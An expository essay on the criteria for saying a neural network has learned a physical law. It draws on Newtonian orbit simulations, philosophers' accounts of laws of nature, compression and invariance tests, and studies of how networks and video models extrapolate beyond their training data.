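# Criteria for Saying a Neural Network Has Learned a Physical Law

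## Predicting a system and knowing its law

A physical law is a relation among physical quantities that holds across many cases. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, says that the pull between two bodies weakens with the square of the distance between them, whether the bodies are a planet and a star or a cannonball and the Earth. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Scientists train these networks on records and simulations of weather, fluids, molecules and planets, and many of the networks predict those systems very accurately. Accurate prediction does not by itself show that a network has learned the underlying laws, and researchers disagree about what would.

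Astronomy has an old version of the problem. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Decades later, Isaac Newton found the laws of motion and gravitation from which the ellipses follow. Kepler's rules and Newton's laws predict planetary positions about equally well. But as MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) recounts, Newton's laws also cover cannonballs, tides and satellite launches, while Kepler's rules described planets orbiting the sun.

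### One planet and one sun

The simplest case is a single planet. It is much lighter than its sun, so one can treat the sun as sitting still at the origin, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Planetary Motion* does. Write $\mathbf r = (x, y)$ for the planet's position. Newton's law then gives

$$\text{acceleration} = -\frac{GM\,\mathbf r}{|\mathbf r|^3}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the sun's mass and $|\mathbf r|$ the distance between the two. One of the three powers of distance only cancels the length of $\mathbf r$, which leaves a pull proportional to $1/|\mathbf r|^2$. The minus sign points it at the sun.

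A planet's position alone does not determine its path. In units where $GM = 1$, a planet at (1, 0) moving sideways at speed 1 goes around the sun in a circle. At speed 0.6, it falls inward along an ellipse that takes it within 0.22 of the sun. A system's state is the set of quantities that, together with the law, determine what it does next. Here the state is four numbers, two for position and two for velocity, plus the sun's mass if that can vary. The American Mathematical Society's *Celestial Mechanics on a Graphing Calculator* notes that Newton's laws completely determine the rest from these starting values.

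That does not mean there is a handy formula for the rest. No standard function gives the planet's position at a chosen time, as Peter Magyar's lecture notes *Kepler’s Laws, Newton’s Equations, Euler’s Method* explain. So a solver, a conventional program that approximates a differential equation in small steps, has to work its way along the orbit. Euler's method is the plainest recipe. Pick a short interval $\Delta t$ and keep repeating two updates, with the law supplying the acceleration at each new position:

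$$\text{new position} = \text{position} + \text{velocity} \times \Delta t$$
$$\text{new velocity} = \text{velocity} + \text{acceleration} \times \Delta t$$

Magyar's planetary example uses a more accurate variant, the leapfrog method, in which each position update uses the velocity at the middle of the interval. The planet starts at (1, 0) with velocity (0, 0.6), and $\Delta t = 0.045$. The first two updates move it to (0.9990, 0.0270) and (0.9959, 0.0539), and one orbit takes about 68 updates. Errors accumulate, and Magyar measures a semi-major axis (half the ellipse's length) of 0.613 and a period of 3.040 on the computed orbit, compared with 0.610 and 2.992 from the exact formulas.

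A solver approximates the step map, which takes a system's state at one moment to its state one fixed time step later. Applying the map repeatedly produces the whole trajectory. A simulator's output often includes only the positions.

### Training a network on orbits

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, generated their training data from exactly this equation, with $GM = 1$ and 100 positions per orbit at intervals of 0.2. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position from the positions so far. In the version closest to the physics, training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the total squared distance between the predicted and true positions. Gravity, velocity and force appear nowhere in this procedure. Two successive positions still give the velocity, because they show how far the planet moved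 in one interval. Liu and colleagues point out that for short intervals, the current and previous positions are enough to determine the next.

The network computes many intermediate values, called activations, layer by layer between input and output. The weights are fixed once training ends, but the activations vary with the input. If a network computes the planet's distance from the sun on the way to its answer, that distance will be somewhere in the activations, and a researcher can look for it with a probe, which is a simple, often linear, function trained to read a quantity off them.

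The training distribution is the range and frequency of cases the network was trained on. Liu and colleagues drew their semi-major axes evenly between 0.5 and 2, and their eccentricities (0 for a circle, near 1 for a very stretched ellipse) evenly between 0 and 0.8. A new orbit with axis 1.2 and eccentricity 0.37 is inside this distribution even if the network never trained on that exact orbit. An orbit with axis 5 or any orbit around a sun with $GM = 2$ is out-of-distribution.

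A network is usually tested on held-out data, which come from the same ranges as its training data but were not used in training. The score therefore measures accuracy only within those ranges. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, with one to ten planets each, stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses, and semi-major axes from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the sun. On held-out systems its $R^2$, a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999. That is impressive over such wide ranges, but it does not measure accuracy outside them, where networks often do badly. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) gives the example of a network trained only on smooth flow, which predicts turbulent flow very inaccurately.

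### Five senses of "it learned the law"

Someone who says that a network has learned the law of gravity may mean any of these:

1. It reproduces the trajectories in its training data.
2. It computes the step map, so that it gets the next position right for any state in the range.
3. It responds correctly to changed conditions, such as a heavier sun.
4. It represents the physical variables (velocity, distance, force) in its activations and uses them to reach its output.
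5. It can state the equation.

A program can reproduce trajectories without computing the step map, which takes the system's state at one time step to its state at the next. It can store every training orbit, match the opening positions of a sequence to one of them, and read off what follows. It returns nothing for an orbit it has not stored, so it does not compute the step map. A predictor could also do well without the step map by copying earlier parts of the same record. The slowest planet in Liu and colleagues' range takes 17.8 time units to go round and each record lasts almost 20, so every planet completes at least one lap, and towards the end of each record the predictor could copy the previous lap.

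If a network computes the step map perfectly for all the states in those data, it will still make correct predictions after a planet gets a modest shove in mid-orbit, because the shoved planet is just in another state. But the data don't determine what happens with a heavier sun, because $GM$ was 1 throughout. An acceleration proportional to $GM$ and one proportional to $(GM)^2$ fit the data equally well, yet they differ by a factor of two when $GM$ is 2. The correct step map for $GM = 2$ is the old one with an interval of 0.283 in place of 0.2, and the training data had no examples with that interval. Vafa and colleagues varied the mass of the star, which makes the task harder and more informative.

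Correct responses do not require the physical variables either. A table could list the next position for every pair of successive positions and every solar mass. With three digits for each of the five input numbers, it would have $10^{15}$ entries. It would give the correct next position, up to rounding, after a shove or with a heavier sun, but it would contain no velocities, distances or forces.

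A network may represent the variables in a law and still be unable to produce the formula. If it outputs only a pair of coordinates, it cannot print an equation, whatever it computes internally. Liu and colleagues say that a network like theirs "knows" force but does not explicitly output Newton's equations. To get an equation, a researcher needs a further tool such as symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits given numbers.

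A system can have the last item on this list without the others, though. Any current language model can recite the inverse-square law. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of seven such models on 32 concepts. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify, generate or edit examples of that concept. Performance dropped sharply, and they called the result an illusion of understanding. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) disputes that reading. In people, the abilities to carry out a task, explain it, predict with it and reason about what would have happened otherwise go together, imperfectly. These abilities are less closely linked in language models, so a model that defines a concept correctly but misapplies it may have poorly integrated understanding rather than none. The same work also argues that we cannot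 tell from behaviour alone whether the necessary machinery is missing, present but unused, or working and then overridden. I find that last point persuasive, and it applies to predicting orbits as much as to defining concepts.

Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) make similar distinctions in *LAWFUL*, a method for checking a network against a known law. They ask separately whether a network has learned the law, whether its computation uses what it learned, and whether this holds under all the conditions in which the law does. They say none of these questions is the same as asking whether the model is accurate.

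### Four tests

Besides measuring accuracy on held-out data, researchers can test a network in four main ways. They can test its predictions in unseen conditions, such as orbits larger than any in training. They can intervene, changing one quantity and letting the rest respond, and compare the network's response with the one that follows from the law. They can look in the activations for variables that match physical quantities, then alter those variables to see whether the output changes as the law implies. And they can test transfer by briefly retraining the network on a new task that depends on the same law. Vafa and colleagues' orbit network failed a transfer test when they retrained it to predict forces.

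People who favour different tests often disagree about what they are testing for. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a world model as an internal representation of the state of whatever produces the data, and leave open whether the network can also simulate what happens next. They note that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program had a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues look at behaviour instead, because internal mechanisms are hard to understand and may not reflect what a network does with new data. A network trained on orbits could meet one criterion and not the other.

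### Why accurate predictions leave the law open

All the orbits in Liu and colleagues' data lie between 0.1 and 3.6 units from the sun. Consider a rival to Newton's law that is identical up to 3.6 and beyond that weakens with the cube of the distance:

$$\text{acceleration} = -\frac{3.6\,\mathbf r}{|\mathbf r|^4} \quad \text{for } |\mathbf r| > 3.6$$

The pull does not jump where the two laws join, and they give exactly the same position for every planet in the data at every moment. A million more orbits from the same ranges would not distinguish them. Orbits that reach out to 10 would eliminate this rival, but a rival that departs from Newton's law at 10 would survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the general problem with curves. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point eliminates infinitely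 many of them but leaves infinitely many others.

The lookup table is the extreme case, since it agrees with the law on every stored example but doesn't contain the law. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque imagines a person who cannot add, alone in a room with a book, receiving slips of paper that each list twenty ten-digit numbers. If the book lists the answer to every possible slip, the person can return correct sums without adding. But that book needs $10^{200}$ entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe, and a book with only some of the answers would almost certainly fail on a slip chosen at random. A short book of procedures, built on a table of single-digit sums, also produces correct answers, and Levesque argues that whoever follows it really is adding.

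Size can rule out a lookup table for networks too. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates the size of a program that only stores its tested inputs and outputs. A hundred of each, at a billion bits apiece, take at least 200 billion bits before compression. Vafa and colleagues' network has 109 million weights, or about 3.5 billion bits at 32 bits each. Storing its training data uncompressed would take about 255 billion bits, so the network is not a verbatim copy of that data.

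This argument is weaker for orbits than for sums, because motion under gravity is smooth and a program can estimate the values between table entries. If the table of next positions has only twenty values for each of its five numbers, it shrinks from $10^{15}$ entries to 3.2 million, a manageable size, but loses some accuracy near the sun. Many heuristics also fall between a table and a law. These rules give right answers on familiar cases without following the law that makes the answers right.

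One practical response is to require agreement across a stated family of changes, not just on a sample of outcomes. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) grades laws proposed by language models this way. A proposed law counts as correct if it makes equivalent predictions across the allowed interventions, even if it describes the hidden mechanism differently.

Physicists would reject the patched law of gravity without an experiment, so the curve analogy has limits. Scientists seldom choose a hypothesis by drawing curves through points, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions, and one of two theories with the same consequences can be better supported if it follows from a broader theory that has its own evidence. A network in training has no such outside evidence. Its error is the same under either law, so its prediction at distance 4 depends on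 its inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several. Vafa and colleagues connect this with the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learning algorithm extrapolates better than any other when averaged over every function that could have produced the data. The bias comes partly from choices that look minor, such as how many past positions the network receives. Liu and colleagues found that its activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse most precisely when it received a hundred positions, and the force most precisely when it received two.

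## What philosophers of science require of a law of nature

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* uses two statements to introduce the subject's basic question, how a law differs from a generalisation that merely happens to be true. One is that no gold sphere is a mile wide, and the other is that no uranium sphere is. Both are probably true of the whole universe for all time, but most philosophers would call only the second a law. Uranium would explode long before the sphere reached that size, while the only obstacle to the gold sphere is a shortage of gold. Breadth doesn't explain the difference, because the gold statement covers the universe, while Galileo's law of free fall, by which bodies accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, covers only Earth.

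Training data also contain accidental regularities. In the orbits that Liu and colleagues simulated, every planet stays within 3.6 units of the sun, but only because of the ranges the researchers chose. Newton's law also holds without exception in these data, and a network can lower its error by exploiting either regularity.

### Lawlike statements and counterfactuals

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed that only lawlike statements, meaning those that would be laws if they were true, gain support from their instances. One piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that other pieces do, but one man in a room who is a third son is no evidence that the other men there are third sons, because if they all were, it would be an accident.

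Goodman used an invented colour, grue, to show that it is hard to tell which statements are lawlike. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two statements imply different colours for emeralds that nobody will have examined by that date. The patched law of gravity, which matches Newton's up to a distance of 3.6 but has gravity weaken faster beyond it, is the same kind of rival to Newton's law.

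Goodman's claim also seems too strong. Suppose a visitor asks fifty of the hundred men in a room, and all fifty are third sons. The visitor should expect the next man to be a third son too, perhaps suspecting that someone invited the men for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from such cases that, with suitable background beliefs, almost any generalisation can gain support from its instances. So Goodman's criterion cannot be used to test a network, because applying it requires already knowing which generalisations are lawlike.

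An easier mark to use is that laws support counterfactuals, which are statements of what would have happened had something been different. Newton's law implies that if a planet at distance 1 had been at distance 10, the pull on it would have been a hundredth as strong. The regularity about 3.6 supports no such counterfactual, because a planet that started at distance 5 would not have been within 3.6. If the true law is known, a researcher can give a network such a case and compare its prediction with the true answer.

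### Laws as the best summary

The philosopher David Lewis offered a criterion that does not require sorting statements in advance. He compared true deductive systems, each consisting of a list of true axioms and everything that follows from them. A system is stronger if it implies more, and simpler if its axioms are simpler. These two qualities compete, since a system with every truth as an axiom is very strong but very complicated, while one whose only axiom is 2 + 2 = 4 is simple but implies very little. Lewis identified the laws with the statements that belong to every true system with the best balance of strength and simplicity. The uranium statement arguably qualifies, because it follows from quantum theory and facts about uranium, and quantum theory implies a great deal else. The gold statement would need its own axiom and would add almost nothing to the system's strength.

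Some laws, such as the law of radioactive decay, give only chances. For these, *Three Ontological Options for the Laws of the Best System* (Demarest and Wilhelm, 2026) describes a third virtue, fit. A system fits better if the chances it assigns are closer to the actual frequencies.

The nearest equivalent for a network is description length. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses a standard formula that scores a hypothesis $H$ about data $D$:

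$$L(D,H) = L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

$L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number needed to write down whatever the hypothesis leaves open. The hypothesis compresses the data if the total is smaller than the length of the data written out in full. The weights of Vafa and colleagues' orbit network take up about a seventieth of the space of its training data. A program that numerically integrates Newton's law is a few thousand characters long, roughly a hundred thousand times shorter than the weights. But the size of the weights is only an upper limit on the network's $L(H)$, since the function they compute may have a much shorter description. Symbolic regression on the network's outputs is therefore a reasonable test in Lewis's spirit.

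A serious weakness of the test is that accidents can compress data too. Critics of Lewis point out that the planets of our solar system lie in nearly the same plane. Adding this fact to a system would make the system much stronger and only slightly less simple, but the fact results from how the solar system formed and is not a law. "$GM = 1$" is a similar accident in Liu and colleagues' data. It is very short and fixes the strength of every pull, so the most compact description of the data includes it. A network that treats 1 as a constant of nature compresses those data better than one that leaves the sun's mass open, but it will be wrong about stars with a different mass. Freeborn accepts that compression is not enough, citing image classifiers that rely on texture or background.

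Meyer (2025), in *Best Systems in Lawless Worlds*, objects that Lewis's criterion yields laws even in worlds that have none. Similarly, every data set has a most compact description, so the existence of one does not show that there was a law to learn.

### Simple in which language?

How simple a system is depends on the vocabulary used to state it. The patched law needs two clauses when written in terms of the distance $r$. Now define a new quantity $s$, which equals $r$ up to 3.6 and $r^{3/2}/\sqrt{3.6}$ beyond. In terms of $s$ the patched law has a single clause:

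$$\text{pull} = \frac{1}{s^2}$$

Newton's law now needs two clauses, $1/s^2$ up to 3.6 and $1/(3.6\,s^2)^{2/3}$ beyond.

Lewis knew of an even worse case, a predicate F that is true of everything in the actual world and of nothing in any other possible world. "Everything is F" is one short axiom that implies every truth. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis responded by restricting the vocabulary to perfectly natural properties, those that mark real divisions in nature. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in these terms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*. If distance is natural, $r$ is preferable to $s$. Other philosophers let the laws vary with the choice of basic vocabulary, which would make the patched law a law for anyone who measures in $s$. Urbaniak and Leuridan (2018), in *Challenging Lewis's challenge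 to the best system account of lawhood*, argue that the problem is less dangerous than Lewis thought and needs neither remedy.

For a network, the language is a set of weights. In many networks, each unit outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. With a single input, the output of such a network is a line made of straight segments, and if the network has one layer of these units, each extra bend takes another unit. To compute the pull of gravity from the distance, it needs about thirty segments to match $1/r^2$ to within one per cent between 0.1 and 3.6, if each segment joins two points on the curve. So a formula that is very short in algebra is long in this language. The simplest way to continue beyond 3.6 is to extend the last segment, because that takes no new units. On that line, the pull falls to zero at a distance of about 5.1 and then becomes a push.

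If the same network is given the logarithm of the distance and trained to output the logarithm of the pull, Newton's law becomes a straight line with slope −2, and the patched law has a bend at 3.6. The continuation that is simplest in weights is now Newton's law at every distance. The physics is the same, and only the researcher's choice of how to represent the data has changed. A network's preference for simple solutions is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds, because a solution that is simple in weights may be strange as physics.

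*Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws* addresses the dependence of simplicity on language by treating simplicity as compression and comparing systems using algorithmic information theory. A theorem in that field limits the effect of the choice of language: the shortest descriptions of the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. The theorem helps little when the description is a network's weights, because a network of fixed size is not a general-purpose language, and the fixed amount could be large compared with a law as short as Newton's.

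### Views that give no test

David Armstrong, Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley argued in the late 1970s that a law is more than a regularity, even one that summarises the world well. They held that a law is a relation of necessitation between properties, which Armstrong wrote as N(F,G). For example, being uranium necessitates being less than a mile wide, but being gold does not. This view avoids making laws depend on human ideas of simplicity. Lewis replied that calling the relation "necessitation" does not explain why N(F,G) guarantees that every F is a G. Armstrong later identified the relation with causation between types of event instead of single events.

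Even if this view is right, it cannot be used to test a network. Tooley imagined a world with ten types of particle, and so 55 possible pairings, 54 of which scientists have studied. The remaining pairing is of types X and Y, which never meet. Tooley held that there could still be a law about what would happen if they did, and that nothing that ever happens would settle which law it is. In a simulated world, a programmer could write either of two rules for X and Y into the code, and that code would never run. The training data would be identical under both rules, and so would the network.

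Bas van Fraassen also gives no test, but his reason is that he thinks there are no laws. He points to the problems with Lewis's and Armstrong's accounts, and to the fact that nobody has explained how we could rationally come to believe in a law. He thinks a good theory need only be right about everything observable. On this view, we can ask whether a network's predictions are right, including those nobody has checked, but not whether it has also learned a law.

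### Invariance under intervention

The philosopher James Woodward shifted attention from whether a generalisation is a law to how far it is invariant, meaning that it still holds when someone intervenes on the quantities it relates. For example, a spring's pull is proportional to its stretch whether one stretches it by two centimetres or four, but not if one stretches it until it deforms. Woodward therefore treats invariance as a matter of degree, and a relation can be useful for explanation without holding everywhere. Physicists take a similar view of theories that hold only within a range.

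Invariance rules out relations like the one between a barometer reading and a storm. A low reading means a storm is likely, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Freeborn, who sketches a causal form of understanding without developing it, writes this difference in the notation of computer scientist Judea Pearl. $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{reading} = \text{low})$ is the chance of a storm given that the reading is low, and $P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{reading} = \text{low}))$ is the chance if someone makes it low. A network could forecast storms accurately from barometer readings but fail if someone tampered with the instrument.

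Marc Lange has a stricter idea of stability. A set of truths that includes all its logical consequences is stable if every member would still have been true under any supposition consistent with the set. "Everyone in the room is seated" fails, because someone could have shouted "Fire!" and people would have stood up. Newton's laws together with "$GM = 1$" also fail for a real star, which would have been heavier if it had formed from a larger cloud of gas. This criterion can therefore exclude accidental facts like "$GM = 1$", which compression rewards. A network should keep the law fixed and let the sun's mass vary, and a researcher can check this by changing the mass.

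I think invariance is the most useful of these criteria for networks, because it is testable and comes in degrees. But it doesn't specify which interventions to test, and a heuristic may pass every test if a researcher tries only small changes.

### Laws that are false as stated

Nancy Cartwright argues that the laws of physics, read as descriptions of what happens, are mostly false. Read this way, Newton's law of gravitation gives the total force between any two bodies. But two protons repel each other electrically about $10^{36}$ times as strongly as they attract each other by gravity, so the law gives the wrong force. Adding "if no other forces act" makes the law true, but then it applies only in idealised conditions. Cartwright thinks true laws describe causal powers, which bodies have even when other influences mask them. John Earman and John Roberts reply that Newton's law describes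 only the gravitational part of the force and needs no exceptions.

The dispute affects what to look for in a network trained on charged bodies. If Earman and Roberts are right, the gravitational force is a real quantity, and its absence from the activations would be informative. Cartwright denies that this component force exists, so on her view its absence would be uninformative. On either view, a network that has learned about gravity should still predict correctly when another force also acts, so both support testing its predictions in that case.

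### What "has learned" requires

A condition on laws is not automatically a condition on whatever learns them, because laws are facts about the world and a network is a model of part of it. Lewis used simplicity to decide which truths are laws, but it doesn't follow that a learner must store a law in a simple form. A physicist can know the inverse-square law even though she stores it somewhere among billions of neurons. A learner also doesn't have to classify the law as a law. Roberts compares this with geometry, which has the postulate that two points determine a line but is about points and lines, not postulates.

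Saying that a neural network "has learned the law" might mean that it holds a proposition, has a reliable ability, or contains a certain internal structure. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), focuses on propositions available to the scientist who uses the network. He asks whether training a network and using it to predict an event such as a thunderstorm enables a scientist to understand why the event occurred. To understand this, the scientist must have a correct explanation, accept it with justification, and be able to draw inferences from it. On his account, an explanation is an argument with an extra ingredient, such as a law or a cause.

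Beisbart reconstructs the network's prediction as an argument. The first premise gives the input values, and the second says that the function $f$, which the network computes, correctly maps the real system's inputs to its outputs. The conclusion is the prediction. The second premise is not a known law. It might break down into assumptions that include one, but we can't tell by training and running the network. A conventional weather simulation is different because its programmers put the laws of fluid motion into it.

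In an apparent counterexample from 2023, Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the observed orbits of bodies in the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it by symbolic regression. Beisbart replies that they had built Newton's second and third laws into the network, along with connections that stood for forces between pairs of bodies. He calls this "explanation in, explanation out". This is a fair point about how much the network discovered, but it doesn't show that the network lacks the law. Beisbart's main argument doesn't show this either. It establishes that the scientist doesn't know whether the network contains a law, which is easier to find out in a simulated testbed, where the researcher already knows the law. He also grants that success over an extremely broad range of cases might justify inferring that a network tracks laws, though he thinks present networks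 are too narrow for this.

Freeborn requires an ability and an internal structure but no proposition. His example is a physicist catching a ball. She doesn't solve Newton's equations as it flies towards her, but her brain has some model of how balls move. The model is limited, and she would probably miss the ball on the moon. According to Freeborn, a system "systematically understands" a property of some target if it meets four conditions:

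1. Part of the system is an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. That model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable rules, which he calls bridge principles, connect the model's terms to the target, for example by fixing that two of the inputs are a planet's coordinates.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

One can test for memorising by changing features that should not matter and checking that the prediction stays the same. For example, rotating a whole solar system by 30 degrees should not change a planet's predicted period.

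Freeborn applies these conditions to four cases. In the first, he trained a small network on 262,144 points in space, each labelled with the value of a function that is zero on the surface of a doughnut. The surface on which the trained network's output was zero had exactly one hole, although no training label referred to holes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a table of the same points, with values filled in between them, would also produce a doughnut. The point in the network's favour is that it needed only 4,481 parameters. The network doesn't count the holes itself. A separate program extracts the surface, and Freeborn treats that program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. Whether the fourth condition is met depends on which of these the program is.

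The second case uses the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One version of the system fitted the planet's position in the sky directly as a function of time, which captured the repeating pattern but contained no orbit. Another version assumed an elliptical orbit and learned its parameters, including an eccentricity of 0.096, compared with the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn acknowledges that this version had much of Kepler's insight built in.

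The other two cases are more convincing. In the first, a network learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, training on 60 per cent of the possible pairs. It memorised those pairs first and became nearly perfect on the rest much later. By then, its scores for each answer had a simple periodic structure of the kind the rule implies. In the second, Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello. When they altered its internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed to match.

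From these cases and others, Freeborn proposes the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which holds that networks often capture real regularities, but usually as a patchwork of rules that work locally, in variables that do not match the natural ones. One of his examples is language models that do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics. He argues that patchworks are common because large networks can represent them, training finds them easily, and there is little pressure to replace them once the error is low. In the remainder task, the network needed a penalty on large weights to move beyond memorising.

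The hypothesis is plausible but hard to refute. Freeborn says that understanding comes in degrees and that some networks are not fractured, so successes can count as understanding and failures as fractures. The hypothesis would be more useful if it predicted where the fractures occur. His insistence on internal structure is easier to defend, because researchers can test an ability on only finitely many cases, and knowing how a network produces its answers gives some reason to expect the same ability in untested cases.

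### Mechanisms instead of laws

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, propose that researchers should ask for mechanisms instead of laws. Biology and neuroscience often explain things by showing how parts interact, without any universal law. They define a mechanism as a pair

$$m = (\mathcal V, f)$$

where $\mathcal V$ is a set of entities with their properties and $f$ describes how they change. A law is then a mechanism with exceptionally broad scope. Gravity, for example, could be a single component that takes two masses and their positions and returns a force, and a network could use it for a planet and its star and again for a moon and its planet. They call a model built from such components a Mechanistic World Model. It should find the variables and mechanisms together, reuse them across systems and prefer compact combinations.

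They argue against looking for laws inside ordinary networks because training doesn't push a network to organise its knowledge in this way. As evidence they cite Vafa and colleagues' orbit network, which predicted trajectories well without internalising Newtonian mechanics. That result doesn't establish the general claim, because Liu and colleagues' transformers, also trained only to predict positions, did encode force.

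The proposal leads to a useful test, which is whether a network uses the same component for different systems. But the definition excludes very little. The patched law of gravity and an entire network both satisfy it, since each is a pair of entities and a function. Only the preference for compact and reusable mechanisms can exclude bad ones, and compactness depends on the language used, as it did for Lewis. Conservation laws are another difficulty, because conservation of energy constrains every mechanism rather than describing how anything changes. A network could violate it slightly at each step even if each component looked sensible on its own.

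## Prediction in conditions outside the training data

If a law holds across many conditions, an obvious test is to train a network under some of them and check its predictions under others. Liu and colleagues trained their network on orbits with semi-major axes of at most 2, so an orbit with an axis of 5 would be such a test. The result is hard to interpret unless the researcher states which quantity was outside its training range, how far outside it was, and where the correct answers came from. In weather forecasting, changing only the source of the correct answers can change which model scores best.

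### What counts as outside

A case can be new to a network because it contains a new value, such as an orbital axis of 5, or because it combines familiar values in a new way. Suppose that in training all the heavy suns had close planets and all the light suns had distant ones. A distant planet around a heavy sun is then a new case, although its distance and its sun's mass are both familiar.

One common definition counts a case as outside the training data if it lies beyond the convex hull of the training cases, which in two dimensions is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. The distant planet with the heavy sun is outside the hull. But when each case has very many variables, new cases are very likely to fall outside the hull, so nearly every weather forecast would count as extrapolation, as Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physics-based models outperform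 AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They use a stricter definition, which requires at least one variable to lie beyond its training range and therefore counts the distant planet as inside.

A researcher can also run the network for longer than any training record. The difficulty here is accumulated error, because a planet on a closed orbit keeps returning to the same states and a longer run may contain no unfamiliar ones. Magyar's leapfrog solver applies Newton's law at every step, but it made the period slightly too long, so after about 32 orbits its planet is half an orbit behind the real one. A network that drifts off course in a long run may also have the right law, and a researcher can check this by testing single steps from states late in the run.

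### How a network continues a curve

Suppose a network of rectified linear units, the kind that builds a curve out of straight segments, has learned the attraction $1/r^2$ almost perfectly for distances from 0.5 to 2. At the edge of that range the attraction is 0.25 and its slope is $-2/r^3 = -0.25$. Beyond the edge, the network continues in a straight line:

$$\text{predicted attraction} = 0.25 - 0.25\,(r - 2)$$

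| Distance $r$ | True attraction | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.227 | 0.225 |
| 2.5 | 0.160 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | −0.25 |

A researcher who tested the network no farther than a distance of 2.1 would find an error of less than one per cent and might conclude that it had learned the law. At 4 the network predicts a repulsion four times as strong as the true attraction, and under its predicted force a planet that drifted outward past 3 would speed up and never return. Close to the sun, at 0.25, the network's line gives 8, half the true value of 16.

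The straight line follows from the arithmetic. With one layer of units, the network computes

$$f(r) = c + \sum_i a_i \max(0,\; w_i r + b_i)$$

where $a_i$, $b_i$, $c$ and $w_i$ are weights. Each unit switches on or off at a single distance, $-b_i/w_i$. Past the last of these distances every unit contributes either nothing or a straight line, and a sum of straight lines is straight. More layers do not change this, nor do more inputs, as long as one moves away from the data in a fixed direction. In practice, networks trained in the usual way become nearly straight soon after their data end. The slope varies somewhat from one training run to the next, but no slope gives $1/r^2$.

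The same reasoning identifies cases where such a network should succeed. If a ball moves at constant speed and its last two positions are $x_{n-1}$ and $x_n$, its next position is $2x_n - x_{n-1}$. This rule is linear, so a network that has fitted it accurately at low speeds can extend it to high ones. Gravity also becomes linear if the network works with the logarithms of distance and pull, and the network then correctly predicts a pull of 0.0625 at a distance of 4. Under a patched law that switched from the square to the cube of the distance at 2, it would still predict 0.0625, twice the true value.

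### Video generators and simple mechanics

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested networks that receive only images. They used a simulator to make short videos of coloured shapes that followed known laws. Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball with sideways speed falling under gravity. They used 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million of these videos to train video diffusion models, which generate a clip by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The models had from 22 million to 310 million weights. In each test, the researchers gave a model the first three frames, which are enough to determine the ball's speed, and measured the ball's speed in the frames the model generated.

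Inside the trained range, the 310-million-weight model with the most data had an average speed error of 0.012 on the constant-speed task, close to the 0.010 error that the measuring method alone produces. For balls whose size or speed lay outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce it. A mid-sized model's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. An even larger model, with 456 million weights, did no better. Constant speed is a linear rule, so a network that received coordinates could have continued it. These models had to work from pixels and draw the result, and what they learned about motion did not carry over to new speeds.

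The models' accuracy depended on where the new speeds lay relative to the training speeds. Kang and colleagues trained some models on speeds from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0, leaving out the speeds between. Given a ball at a middle speed, these models tended to speed it up or slow it down towards one of the trained ranges. Models trained with a narrower gap mostly kept the speed correct. In the collision task, the researchers left square regions of starting speeds out of the training data. The models did well in regions surrounded by training data and badly on combinations of speeds outside its convex hull.

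Kang and colleagues concluded that their video models generalise in a "case-based" way, imitating the closest training example. In one experiment, the training balls moved at speeds from 2.5 to 4, and the test balls moved more slowly. A model trained only on rightward motion made the slow balls move too fast. A model also trained on mirrored videos sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction mid-clip, which violates the law of inertia.

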